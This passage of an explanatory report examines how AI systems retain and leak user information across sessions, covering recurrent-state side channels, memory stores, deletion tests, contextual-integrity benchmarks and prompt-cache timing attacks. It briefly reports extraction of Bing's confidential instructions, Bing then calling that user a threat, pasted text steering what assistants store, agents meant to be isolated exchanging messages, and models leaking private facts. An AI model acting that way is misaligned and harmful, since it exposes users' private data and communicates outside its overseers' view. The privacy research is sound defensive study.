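A limit on session length does much less to protect facts that come out early. Conversations in the experiment by Wang and colleagues averaged 12 user turns, which was enough to reveal a third of the profile. To prevent this with a length limit alone, an operator would have to make sessions shorter than an ordinary conversation.

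Splitting by task can help with these because it stops the solver from combining facts, although the operator's logs would still contain everything. In the most revealing of the simulated chats, GPT-5.4 inferred that the user was a 43-year-old woman who works in medicine, lives with her child, has diagnoses of anxiety and depression, and received counselling within the past year. Each of these facts fits a great many people, but far fewer fit all of them. If she had asked about work in one episode and about her mood in another, neither episode would have given the solver all of these facts. Similarly, a solver that writes the review committee's email in a fresh episode, with only the facts the email needs, can't leak the adoption books because they aren't in its context window.

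How much users lose when a model's memory is limited depends on how often their requests rely on something said much earlier. Behnam and colleagues checked a random sample of 1,169 messages from their companion users and found that 3.4% needed anything from outside the current thread, or 1.3% excluding those that referred to something still on the screen. In a broader test with more messages that depended on the past, replies scored 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 2 with either three or ten preceding messages, and 1.43 with none.

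Splitting a session harms replies to the few messages that rely on the past. The furthest message they needed was typically more than 2,000 messages back. A window of 8,000 tokens included the needed material in 11% of cases, and one of 128,000 tokens in 45%. Where a good reply used this material, supplying it raised the score by 0.455. Splitting may do more harm in other work than in companion chat. For example, an agent repairing a large program constantly relies on what it did an hour ago, and after a split someone would have to tell it again.

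Current systems are bad at recognizing when a request calls for old messages, which makes it hard to keep episodes short and bring those messages back only when needed. Behnam and colleagues tried a detector that read each message and the three before it. It caught 6 of the 40 messages that needed the past and raised 40 false alarms. Supplying the history every time also causes problems. When the researchers gave models ten earlier messages on occasions that called for none, the models brought up the past 61% of the time. Anthropic cites declining response quality as a reason to compact long conversations.

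Another option is to let the episode continue but remove personal details from the summaries. Kaneko and colleagues tried this with their session summaries on two open-weight models. The agent kept most of the helpfulness it had gained from memory but lost most of the gain in coherence, meaning how well its replies followed from what the user had said in earlier sessions. Their instruction not to state or assume personal attributes left helpfulness unchanged and preserved most of the gain in coherence, but it doesn't remove anything users have already typed into the window.

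## Does limiting a system's memory limit what it can know about a user?

Keeping personal details out of a summary depends on a model following its instructions. A cap on the size of the memory works whether or not the model cooperates. If the solver's state $S_t$ takes up $M$ bits, it can have at most $2^M$ different values, and therefore

$$I(U; S_t) \le H(S_t) \le M.$$

The limit holds however long the solver runs, and the same $M$ bits have to store everything the solver remembers about every user and every other subject. A true reset amounts to setting $M$ to zero.

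### How little room a fact needs

There are about 8 billion people, and $\log_2(8 \times 10^9) \approx 32.9$, so 33 bits are enough to single out any one of them. Five typed characters take up more memory than that. In a company of 1,000 people, 10 bits are enough.

A written profile can hold much more than the roughly 33 bits needed to pick out one person among everyone alive. If a model's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, each token can carry up to 16 bits, so a profile of 500 tokens, about a page, can carry up to 8,000 bits. Ordinary prose is predictable, so a real profile contains far less, but even 800 bits would be about 24 times that minimum.

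A system with very little memory can still combine many weak hints. The solver that guesses whether a user has young children from hints that are right 55% of the time reaches 98% accuracy after 401 queries. It can discard each query and store only the number of hints for "yes" minus the number for "no", which lies between −401 and 401 and fits in 10 bits.

It can manage with fewer. Suppose the solver has a counter with 32 positions, which takes 5 bits. The counter moves up one for a hint that the user has children and down one for a hint that the user has none, and it stays put when it reaches either end. The solver guesses from the half the counter is in. With $n$ positions, the long-run error is

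$$\frac{1}{1 + (55/45)^{n/2}},$$

which is about 4% for 32 positions and 17% for 16.

Statisticians have known since the 1960s that telling two biased coins apart can take very little memory. According to *Deterministic Finite-Memory Bias Estimation* (2022), Thomas Cover described a machine in 1969 that does it with only four states, or two bits, and its error approaches zero as the number of flips grows. The machine's rule changes with time, so it needs a clock. In *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023), Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz note that three states are enough if the clock isn't counted as memory. They consider this result absurd and leave such machines out of their survey, because keeping time uses memory too. But a server already has a clock, which people would not normally count as memory of a user.

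These machines work because somebody chose the question in advance. A memory cap does restrict a solver that has to be ready for any question. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that models with a fixed-size memory are limited in how long a string they can copy, and found that such models did much worse than ordinary ones at retrieving information from their context. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) similarly shows that a simplified one-layer version of Mamba, a fixed-memory design, can recall a list of facts if its memory grows in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. So a tight cap can stop a solver from keeping a transcript, but it will still leave room for a conclusion about the user.

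### Attention and recurrence

Most language models rely on attention. For every token, each layer stores a key and a value, and later tokens look up the values whose keys match their queries. These keys and values form the KV cache, which grows with the conversation, so $M$ grows too.

A recurrent layer has a table of numbers whose size never changes. In the simplest kind, linear attention, each token adds the product of its key $k_t$ and value $v_t$ to the table $R$:

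$$R_t = R_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top.$$

*Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) explains that this rule removes nothing, so old associations remain until later ones happen to blur them. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) describes newer rules that let the model erase some of what it stored earlier. Many recent models are hybrids of recurrent and attention layers. The Qwen3.5 family has three recurrent layers for each attention layer, and the memory used by its attention layers still grows.

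Engineers adopted recurrent layers to save computation, and the fixed-size state these layers keep is large. In Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, the state has 4,718,592 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is about 75 million bits, enough for more than 9,000 profiles of 8,000 bits. The fixed size therefore places no meaningful limit on what the model can know about one user.

The state's contents matter more than its size. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had two hybrid models read a text, then erased either the KV cache or the recurrent state before asking a question. The models kept 64 to 98% of their normal accuracy at looking up specific items when they had only the KV cache, and got none right when they had only the recurrent state.

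Instructions showed the opposite pattern. After reading an instruction to answer only in a certain language, the models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy at following it with only the recurrent state, and about 1% with only the KV cache. A model with only the KV cache could name French as the required language and still reply in English.

The recurrent state also blurred details. After reading a list that included "bed", "pillow" and "dream", a model with only the recurrent state wrongly identified "sleep" as a word on the list. This offers users little protection, because the gist of a conversation about an illness may be the sensitive part. Afendulev and colleagues also warn that their tests show what the model uses, and that the state may contain more.

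### Reading a user from the recurrent state

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, tested what an outsider could learn from a model's recurrent state. The observer never sees the conversation, but knows which model is running and practises on invented histories with known answers. The observer then reads a small part of the state left by a new person's conversation. The researchers round each number in that part to eight binary digits, and the observer learns only how many of those digits are ones.

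The researchers ran the test on Qwen3.5-2B twice, each time with 128 new invented people. Each person had a private condition and a secret word, and the application had given the model rules for replying to commands such as PING. Every item had four possible values. The observer read 8,192 numbers, or 0.17% of the state.

| What the observer guessed | Run 1 | Run 2 | Pure chance |
|---|---|---|---|
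| Private condition | 83.6% | 89.1% | 25% |
| Secret word | 43.0% | 33.6% | 25% |
| Rule for replying to PING | 50.0% | 47.7% | 25% |
| Condition and secret word together | 36.7% | 29.7% | 6.25% |

All the guesses came from the same 8,192 numbers. On a second model, Granite-4.0-H-350M, the observer guessed the condition correctly for 69% of the test records in one run and 83% in the other. When the researchers added heavy random noise to the readings, accuracy fell to between 37 and 42%. But an observer who had worked out in advance which numbers to read reached 75% with only 32 of the 5.5 million.

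The observer could also estimate traits. Fu and colleagues gave Qwen comments by 300 synthetic authors and estimated each author's age from exact values of 0.17% of the state. The estimates were off by 6.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. Estimates of sex, relationship status and education were also more accurate than guessing the most common answer.

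Some of the information remained after the subject changed. The researchers continued the Qwen conversations with up to 24 turns of public material and applied the observer's original method without retraining. After 24 turns, the observer still identified the condition for 42.2% of people, compared with 21.1% for control conversations with the same public turns but a different private condition. For the response rule, the figures were 45.3% and 25.8%. These conversations were under 1,000 tokens long, so they provide little evidence of what remains after a month of chat.

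To test whether the model still used the information, Fu and colleagues took pairs of conversations that differed in how the model should reply to the command VERIFY. Just before the command arrived, they copied the recurrent state of one conversation (the donor) into the other, leaving the KV cache unchanged. In all 384 pairs, the model's scores moved towards the donor's reply. The average shift was 1.81 logits, the units of a model's raw scores, which multiplies the odds of the donor's reply over the original one by about six. With 24 public turns in between, the shift was 1.59 logits, or a factor of about five. Copying a conversation's own state back into it changed nothing.

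The transplants show that an old instruction still affects a later answer. They are weaker evidence about personal facts, because the pairs differed in a rule the application set. A shift in the odds also doesn't always change the reply.

An observer may not need access to the state. In another test, a user with an ordinary account on a shared graphics processor measured the whole device's power use while sending public requests to other people's stored sessions. The user then estimated the ages of 60 synthetic authors with an average error of 9.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for guessing the median. The gain is small for the work involved, and part of it may come from the KV cache, which the sessions kept along with the state.

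All the people in these experiments were synthetic, and the researchers attacked only systems they ran themselves. For most of the private facts, the attacker also only had to choose among four known options, which is much easier than recovering an unknown diagnosis. Still, the results support Fu and colleagues' advice that operators protect a stored recurrent state as carefully as the prompt that produced it, and clear or recompute it when a session ends.

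### Taking one fact back out

A KV cache has separate entries for each token, so an operator can at least find the ones for a sentence the user wants removed, but a recurrent state has no such entries. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (Ramesh, 2026) tested several ways to delete a record from Kimi Linear, a hybrid model, using 40 invented conversations.

Telling the model to forget did little, and it still gave the deleted value in 33 of the 40 cases. When Ramesh hid the record's entries in the KV cache, the model never gave the value. But someone who already suspected a particular value and could see the model's probabilities could use them to test the guess. This test scored 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

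Subtracting the record's contribution doesn't undo its effect on how the model processes everything after it. Ramesh gives an example with a state that is a single number. Just after the record, the state is 2, and it would have been 1 without the record, so the record's contribution is 1. Because of the record, the model adds 1 for the next message, where it would otherwise have added 0. The state is now 3, and subtracting the record's contribution leaves 2, but a model that had never seen the record would be at 1.

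The method that worked was a partial reset. Ramesh restored a copy of the state from before the record and ran the rest of the conversation through the model again without the record. In every number he checked, the result matched a model that had never seen the record, both in these 40 conversations and in 40 others. The replay takes more computation the longer the conversation after the record. It also keeps the assistant's earlier replies, so if one of them hinted at the deleted fact, the hint returns to the state.

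### State that is uninformative about each person

Pan-privacy restricts what a system's internal state can depend on. Dwork, Naor and colleagues, who were worried about subpoenas, proposed it in 2010 in *Pan-Private Streaming Algorithms*. American baseball players had given urine samples for a statistical study of drug use. Criminal investigators later used the samples, and 104 players who had tested positive lost their privacy.

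Dwork and colleagues point out that a system with a small memory can still hold information about individual users. A program that keeps a few random records and discards the rest has a small state, but a subpoena would expose everyone whose record it kept. They call a program pan-private if its internal state and outputs would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. This definition applies differential privacy to the internal state as well as the outputs, and the parameter epsilon limits how much the probabilities can differ.

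Suppose an operator wants to know what share of 10,000 users have ever asked about a certain medicine. In the paper's method, the software keeps one bit for each user and sets it at the start by a fair coin flip. Whenever a user asks about the medicine, the software replaces that user's bit with a new random one, which is 1 with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon/4$, or 62.5% for $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Each new draw has the same odds, so the bit is as likely to be 1 after ten questions as after one.

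Now an intruder copies the table and finds a 1 beside somebody's name. If the intruder had thought it equally likely that this person had or hadn't asked, the chance is now

$$\frac{0.625}{0.625 + 0.5} \approx 56\%.$$

On average, the bit gives the intruder about 0.011 bits of information about whether the person asked. The operator can still estimate the share of users who asked. If 3,000 of 10,000 users have asked, about $3{,}000 \times 0.625 + 7{,}000 \times 0.5 = 5{,}375$ of the bits are 1. The total would be about 5,000 if no one had asked and about 6,250 if everyone had. The operator's estimate is then $375/1{,}250 = 30\%$, with a typical error of about four percentage points. The full method also adds a little noise to the published figure.

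A table of 10,000 bits can reveal almost nothing about any one user, while the 10-bit counter of hints is enough to tell whether somebody has young children. The table protects people less well if the operator keeps many such tables. In *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues, 2010), the epsilons of separate releases add up in the worst case. With 24 tables, one per topic, the total epsilon is 12, compared with 0.5 for a single table. In principle, the tables could then shift the odds of a claim about one person by a factor of more than 160,000.

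The basic guarantee also covers only one look at the state. Another of the 2010 methods uses a counter that starts at a random position, moves forward one step each time the user appears, and wraps round. Suppose it has seven positions, numbered 0 to 6. Someone who sees it once, at 3, learns nothing about how often the user has appeared, because every position was equally likely. If they see it at 5 the next day, they know that the user has been back, probably twice.

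Dwork and colleagues proved that no pan-private program with finite memory can estimate a share like the one in the medicine example if an intruder may look at its memory twice without the operator knowing. If the operator does know, as with a subpoena, the program can randomize the bits again after each intrusion, but it loses accuracy every time.

*Local Pan-Privacy for Federated Analytics* (Feldman, McMillan and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder case, a shared computer in a library, where the next visitor can inspect the memory after each use. Protecting users by randomness alone multiplies the error by the square root of the number of time steps. With 10,000 devices and 100 steps, an error of around 100 devices becomes one of around 1,000. The paper proposes encrypting the state so that only the server can decrypt it. The device can update the state without being able to read it, and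 the accuracy is nearly as good as without the extra protection.

That works for statistics, where the device never needs to interpret what it has stored. An assistant that is supposed to remember a user's nut allergy has to read its own memory, and that memory has to differ because of that user. Pan-privacy at the level of the whole user rules this out by definition. A service could use it to learn that a third of its users prefer short answers, but not to remember which users do.

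## What do saved memories and document stores carry between sessions?

A memory store is outside the model, so the model can start every chat from the same saved state and still have access to more information about the user each month.

### From a remark to a later prompt

Suppose a user asks in March for a lunchbox recipe without nuts for her son. A model reads the chat, immediately or later in the background, and extracts what looks worth keeping, such as "The user's son has a nut allergy". The software saves that sentence in a store linked to her account. In April she opens a new chat and asks for picnic ideas. The software selects stored items that might help and places them in the context window before her question, and the model suggests a picnic without nuts.

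Let $D_t$ be the contents of the store after session $t$, and $N_t$ the new text in that session. Then

$$D_t = w(D_{t-1}, N_t), \qquad X_t = \big(r(D_{t-1}, N_t),\; N_t\big),$$

where $w$ is the rule for writing to the store, $r$ is the rule for selecting from it, and $X_t$ is everything that reaches the solver. The operator still resets the solver, and its answer is still $f(s_0, X_t)$. But the store follows the same kind of update rule as a system that learns as it goes, so facts from any earlier session can reach the solver inside the query.

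Mistakes can enter when the software writes a memory. The user in the example never mentioned an allergy, and her son's school may just ban nuts. Once the software has saved the guess, the model receives it as a fact in later chats. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) cites earlier research on ChatGPT in which 96% of memory entries did not come from a user's request to remember something, and 28% contained personal information.

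Systems select saved items in one of two ways, and many do it by searching the store. A small model turns each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The software then fetches the items whose lists are closest to the question's. Assistants use the same method to answer from document stores, which may hold passages cut from a company's handbook or a user's own files.

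The other method is to put all the saved notes at the top of every conversation. Models with long context windows have made this popular, according to *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025). It avoids the risk that the search misses something useful, but a request for picnic ideas then brings notes about the user's debts and divorce into the context window along with the note about nuts.

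### ChatGPT and two rivals

When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in 2024, it was a list of separate saved facts. In April 2025 the company let ChatGPT draw on earlier chats beyond that list, using a background process it calls "dreaming" to pick out useful information, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. In an example from OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, if someone once said they liked Thai food, ChatGPT may take this into account when they ask what to have for lunch.

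*ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a newer version of ChatGPT's memory that also updates memories as time passes. Windows Report gives OpenAI's own test results, in which factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026 and long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. These gains affect users' privacy because more of what they once typed reaches later prompts.

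A tight storage limit would restrict this, but OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can reference from past chats. ChatGPT can also use remembered details, such as location or diet, to write web search queries, so a stored fact may leave the conversation even if it never appears in the reply.

Anthropic's Claude has had a comparable memory since the summer of 2025, and it is on by default. Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* describes a store organized by topic, which users can edit or delete one topic at a time. A recent update added a switch, off by default, for sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics. Claude never saves government ID numbers. Users can pause the memory or reset it to start from scratch.

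Google's Gemini has separate settings for saving chats to a user's account and for building a profile from them, according to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*. Switching off the profile stops Gemini from adding facts but doesn't delete the ones it has. Paying users in the United States can edit a summary of the profile line by line, although Gemini keeps a timestamped history of the edits.

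### What deleting a chat removes

Archiving a ChatGPT chat does not delete any of its data. A deleted chat disappears from the user's history at once, but permanent removal can take up to 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*, deletion also covers any data the chat retained from connected apps, such as Gmail.

Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that ChatGPT made from it, because OpenAI stores the two separately. Deleting the memory leaves the chat, where ChatGPT may find the same information if it can refer to past chats. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats either, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns it back on. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up but leaves the source in place.

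To remove mentions of the nut allergy, the user would have to delete the saved memory and the March chat, and check the memory summary, archived chats and files. They would also have to disconnect any app that contains a mention, such as a mailbox with a letter from the school. Even then, OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues tested how well deletion works. They invented two people, each with 83 attributes such as illnesses, debts and family events, and chose unusual values that a model would be unlikely to guess. They opened free accounts for these people on ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion app. In the main condition, the invented users mentioned their attributes during ordinary tasks and never asked the assistant to remember anything.

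The researchers first deleted the chats but kept the saved memory, then looked for each attribute on the memory page and in the assistant's answers. They counted an attribute as stored if they found it at least once. In a separate condition, they also tried to delete the saved memory, waited 48 hours and asked again.

| Service | Attributes stored after chats were deleted | Attributes shown on the memory page | Direct questions that revealed the attribute, chats deleted | Direct questions that revealed the attribute, after full deletion |
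|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | none | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | none | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |

ChatGPT's memory page showed 33 of the 67 attributes that ChatGPT had stored about a user. After full deletion, ChatGPT still revealed details including a bowel disease, drug use and the approval of a work visa. Replika revealed attributes in answer to 13.4% of direct questions.

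The 48-hour wait is too short to establish that the services keep these facts for good, since OpenAI can take up to 30 days to delete a chat. The researchers cleared ChatGPT's chats and its list of saved memories, but OpenAI now says to check the memory summary too. Gemini's option to delete all memories wasn't available during the test, so they could only repeat the chat deletion, and the fall in Gemini's rate to zero may reflect delay or chance. Copilot's results were also erratic. In a second condition with different chats, full deletion brought its rate down to 1.9%. The test covered only two invented people on free accounts, so it can't establish how large the problem is, but it shows that an assistant may still recall facts for days after a user tries to delete them.

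In that second condition, users pasted in text about themselves that happened to contain phrases such as "remember", then asked for help with it. The share Copilot stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%, and the share Claude stored rose from 31.3% to 47.0%. Claude had stored no identifiers, such as phone numbers or legal names, from ordinary chats, but it stored half of them from the pasted text. The software apparently treated words inside a document as the user's request. Someone who sends the user an email could therefore influence what the assistant keeps.

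### Facts in the wrong place

A stored fact can be useful in one message and harmful in another. Details of a patient's medication belong in a letter to a doctor but usually not in one to a landlord. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of its setting.

Mireshghallah and colleagues built their test, CIMemories, on this idea. It has ten invented people with an average of 147 attributes each, which a model generated from life events such as a promotion or a spouse's affair. Each person has about 46 tasks, each a message to a particular recipient, such as a loan request to a bank officer. For each task, the researchers put all the person's memories into the prompt, using ChatGPT's template from September 2025, and asked the model being tested to write the message.

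GPT-5 judged whether each attribute belonged in the message for each task from the viewpoints of three kinds of people, ranging from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned. The researchers kept only the judgments on which all three agreed. A typical task had about 7 necessary attributes and 84 inappropriate ones, and the remaining 56 or so were counted as neither.

The main measure asks, for each attribute $a$ that some tasks should leave out, whether the model ever reveals it in one of those tasks. If $y_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th reply to task $t$, and $R(y,a)$ is 1 when reply $y$ states the attribute and 0 otherwise, then

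$$\text{Violation@}n = \operatorname*{mean}_{a}\; \max_{t,\; i \le n} R(y_{t,i}, a),$$

where the maximum covers only the tasks in which $a$ is inappropriate. A second measure, completeness, is the average share of necessary attributes that the model included.

| Model | Inappropriate attributes revealed at least once, five replies per task | Necessary attributes included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
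| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

In one reply, the model told a landlord that the user's nursing licence had been suspended. In another, a bank's loan officer learned that the user had lost 17 kilograms. Models usually drew on the right area of the user's life but shared too much from it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, but also 14.3% of those it shouldn't have received.

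Mireshghallah and colleagues see a trade-off between sharing necessary facts and withholding the rest. The trade-off is weak across models, since GPT-5 included nearly as many necessary facts as Qwen-3 32B with little more than a third of the violations. It was much clearer within GPT-5. When the prompt told the model to put privacy first, it left out more of everything, including what the recipient needed. When the prompt stressed completing the task, the model included more necessary facts but also committed more violations. Reasoning before answering reduced violations in a Qwen-3 model with almost no loss of completeness. Increasing model size within that family helped only up to a point.

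Violations grew with use. With one reply per task, GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the attributes inappropriately after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five replies per task, the figure after 40 tasks was 25.1%. Small chances add up quickly when a single slip counts. If a fact has a probability $p$ of slipping into each reply, the chance that it has done so at least once after $k$ independent replies is

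$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

so a 1% chance per reply becomes 33% after 40 replies.

The same formula shows that GPT-5 was not equally likely to leak every attribute. If it had been, going from one reply to five would have raised the leak rate from 9.6% to about 40%. The rate reached only 25.1%, so some attributes must have leaked repeatedly while others were much safer. Even so, the same prompt often revealed different facts on different runs, so a user who checks one draft learns little about what the next will contain.

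Unlike a solver that gathers hints, the landlord, the bank and the employer each receive a few misplaced facts, and none of them has the full 25.1% unless they share what they received. The five-reply figure also counts drafts that a user might never send. For one person who sends one message per task, 9.6% is the better estimate, and it would rise with further tasks.

In another test, using five of the profiles, the researchers kept the necessary facts constant and gradually added inappropriate ones to GPT-5's memory. Violations rose steadily, while completeness stayed the same. A growing store can therefore make an assistant leak more without making it better at its task.

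CIMemories probably overstates the problem for assistants that search their memories and select a few, because it always supplies all of them. It may also understate the problem, because the judge counted an attribute as revealed only if the message stated its full value. Fairoze and colleagues, using the same invented people, found that a reply can also give away facts it never mentions. GPT-5 labelled the data and was also tested on it, which may have favoured it. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticizes the released data because many memories make sense only alongside others and a large share of the labels is missing. Some labels may have been left out deliberately, since the design excludes disputed cases.

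All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. Training can reduce the violations. *It Takes Two* (2026) ran the test on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, and found that its violation rate reached about 26% after 48 tasks, while a version trained to judge which facts suit which setting stayed below 5%. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning, such as training a model to be more helpful, can weaken its ability to tell necessary facts from inappropriate ones, so that it may mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

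An assistant that can act for the user may send a remembered fact where it doesn't belong, without anyone reading it first. Jarin and colleagues connected Gemini to an email account and gave it prompts designed to draw out memories. They counted a fact as leaked only if it appeared in the delivered email but not in the current chat. Facts leaked in 31.9% of cases, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name and emergency treatment after a miscarriage. Identifiers such as passport numbers mostly stayed private. The other four assistants didn't send emails on their own in these tests, so the researchers couldn't compare them.

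### Stores that serve several people

A workplace assistant may answer one employee from a store of many people's emails, meeting notes and files. *CI-Work* simulated such workplaces and tested whether AI agents passed on essential information while withholding sensitive details they had retrieved. Depending on the model, agents broke the rules in 15.8 to 50.9% of cases, and agents that did the work better often broke them more frequently.

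A family that shares one account has a similar problem, since what one person tells the assistant can appear in another's chat. Jarin and colleagues also cite studies in which outsiders extracted stored memories without special access, although such research has mostly used systems the researchers built themselves.

Operators can put access controls in two places. They can let the model read everything and instruct it to respect permissions, which relies on the kind of judgement that failed in CIMemories. Or the software can check permissions before it selects anything. Suppose Anna asks a question and the software searches only $D^A$, the records she may see. Ben's private records $D^B$ then never reach the solver, and its answer $Y$ satisfies

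$$I(D^B; Y \mid D^A, N) = 0,$$

where $N$ is Anna's question. This holds however poor the model's judgement is and however cleverly Anna words her request. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) takes this approach, and *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) extends permission checks to the whole life of a stored memory.

The guarantee depends on $D^A$ containing nothing that came from Ben's records, which is hard to ensure when the software saves summaries. Suppose it reads Ben's calendar and Anna's project notes and saves the sentence "The launch is late because Ben is having treatment". If it labels the sentence as project information, the permission check will let the whole team see it. To prevent this, the software has to apply the restrictions of every source to the sentence, but then Anna can't see it even though half of it came from her own notes. Stores that keep only checked solutions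 to problems, with nothing about the people who asked, avoid much of this difficulty.

Consumer assistants offer a simpler separation, by project. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's project-only memory lets chats inside a project draw on one another but not on outside chats, and outside chats can't draw on the project. Claude's projects also have their own memory. If the user had discussed the nursing licence and the landlord's letter in different projects, this would have kept the licence out of the letter. It would also keep the nut allergy out of a holiday plan unless she mentioned it again.

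None of these controls helps if anyone can read the database. Fu and colleagues point to a 2026 case in which a misconfigured backend, the server side of an app, made users' messages to an AI assistant publicly readable. The title of their source, a February 2026 report by Malwarebytes Labs, puts the scale at 300 million messages tied to 25 million users. That is an average of 12 messages per user, enough to reveal about a third of a profile in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Resetting the model would have made no difference, because anyone could read the messages without using it.

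### Stores that nobody built

A system has a memory if it can read what an earlier session left behind, even if nobody meant to give it one. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began each conversation without a record of previous ones, but it could search the web, and users were posting their conversations with it online. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, had got it to reveal its confidential instructions and published them on Twitter. When he later asked the chatbot what it thought of him, it searched the web, found reports of this, and replied that he was a threat to its security.

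In terms of the equations above, the public web had become the store $D_t$. Users and journalists wrote to it, and a search engine selected from it. Microsoft could not clear this store, and the user couldn't delete entries that other people had copied.

Agents that work with files and tools can leave information in many more places, such as shared folders, code comments and support tickets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to work in isolation had been exchanging messages. An operator who wants a true reset has to find every place the solver can write to and later read from, and either clear it between episodes or block access to it. For a model with web access, these places include anything its users publish online.

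## Can one user's prompts reach another through a shared cache?

A prompt cache can survive a reset, and some operators have let all their customers share one. The cache gives the model no information beyond what is already in the current prompt, which makes it safer than a memory store or a shared folder. But a person who times the replies can sometimes tell that someone else recently sent the same text.

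### Why a cache hit is faster

A model first reads the whole prompt, computing keys and values for every token, and then writes its reply one token at a time. Reading the prompt takes up much of the time to first token, which is the wait before the reply begins.

Each token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts open with the same 2,000 tokens, the model would compute the same results for them twice, so the server stores the results the first time and loads them the second. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, describes how vLLM, a popular program for running language models, does this:

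1. The server cuts the prompt into blocks, by default of 16 tokens.
2. It computes a hash of the first block, a short code that in practice no other text will produce. It then hashes each later block together with the hash before it: $h_0 = H(\text{block}_0)$ and $h_j = H(h_{j-1}, \text{block}_j)$.
3. It looks up the hashes in order and loads the stored results until it reaches a hash it doesn't have.
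4. The model processes the rest of the prompt, and the server stores those results too.

Because each hash includes the previous one, a difference between two prompts changes every hash from that point on. Prompts that first differ at token 1,990 can share 124 blocks, but prompts that first differ at token 5 share none.

Addagada timed Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, on one graphics processor. With an opening of 2,119 tokens, the first token of the reply took 149.6 milliseconds when the server had to process the opening and 32.8 when it had already stored the results. With 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds. A test with different software on an Apple chip also showed a gap, with times of 1,861 and 173 milliseconds.

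### What reaches the model

Reusing an exact opening doesn't change the answer. If $C_n$ is the content of the cache when query $n$ arrives, then

$$a_n = f(s_0, q_n), \qquad T_n = \tau(C_n, q_n, \text{load}),$$

where $T_n$ is the time to first token. Other people's prompts affect $T_n$ but not $a_n$, so the solver learns nothing about them.

Real servers come very close to this. Microsoft states that prompt caching does not affect the content of a response. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) noticed differences of around one part in 10,000 or less in the embeddings from an OpenAI model when the reply came fast enough to suggest a cache hit. They suspect that the server stored the keys and values with less precision. Such rounding might reveal that a hit occurred, but nothing more about the earlier prompt.

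Other caches store finished answers. An exact-response cache returns a stored answer when someone sends an identical prompt. A semantic cache also does so when the prompt's embedding is close enough to that of an earlier one. On a cache hit the model doesn't run, so the answer to query $n$ may be $f(s_0, q_m)$, where $q_m$ is somebody else's question. Suppose an employee asks whether she can take paid leave during chemotherapy, and the answer refers to her treatment. A colleague who asks a similar question about medical leave could receive that answer word for word, even if the model has been reset.

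Semantic caches also reveal more through timing, because a hit saves the time needed to write a whole reply. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, built one and stored answers on 40 medical topics. An observer could tell whether someone had asked about a particular topic in 99% of trials, compared with 50% by chance, and could pick the right topic out of all 40 in 54 to 62% of trials, compared with 2.5% by chance.

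### The 2024 audit

In September and early October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested 17 companies that sell access to models. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%, and the researchers measured how long the first token of the reply took to arrive. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for new prompts, and reported caching only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

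Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight companies, and at seven of those, one customer's prompt could speed up a reply to an unrelated customer. OpenAI was among the seven because of its embedding model. Its chat model GPT-4o mini shared a cache only within a customer's organization, as did Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, and both companies had documented this. After the researchers reported their findings privately, at least five companies made changes, such as ending sharing between organizations. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

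The audit showed that an outsider could test a guess about a long prompt, but the researchers tried and failed to read an unknown one. They couldn't reliably detect a match that was longer by a single token, and one wrong guess makes every later guess useless. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the first attempt caches the guess itself, and later attempts may hit that entry instead of another user's.

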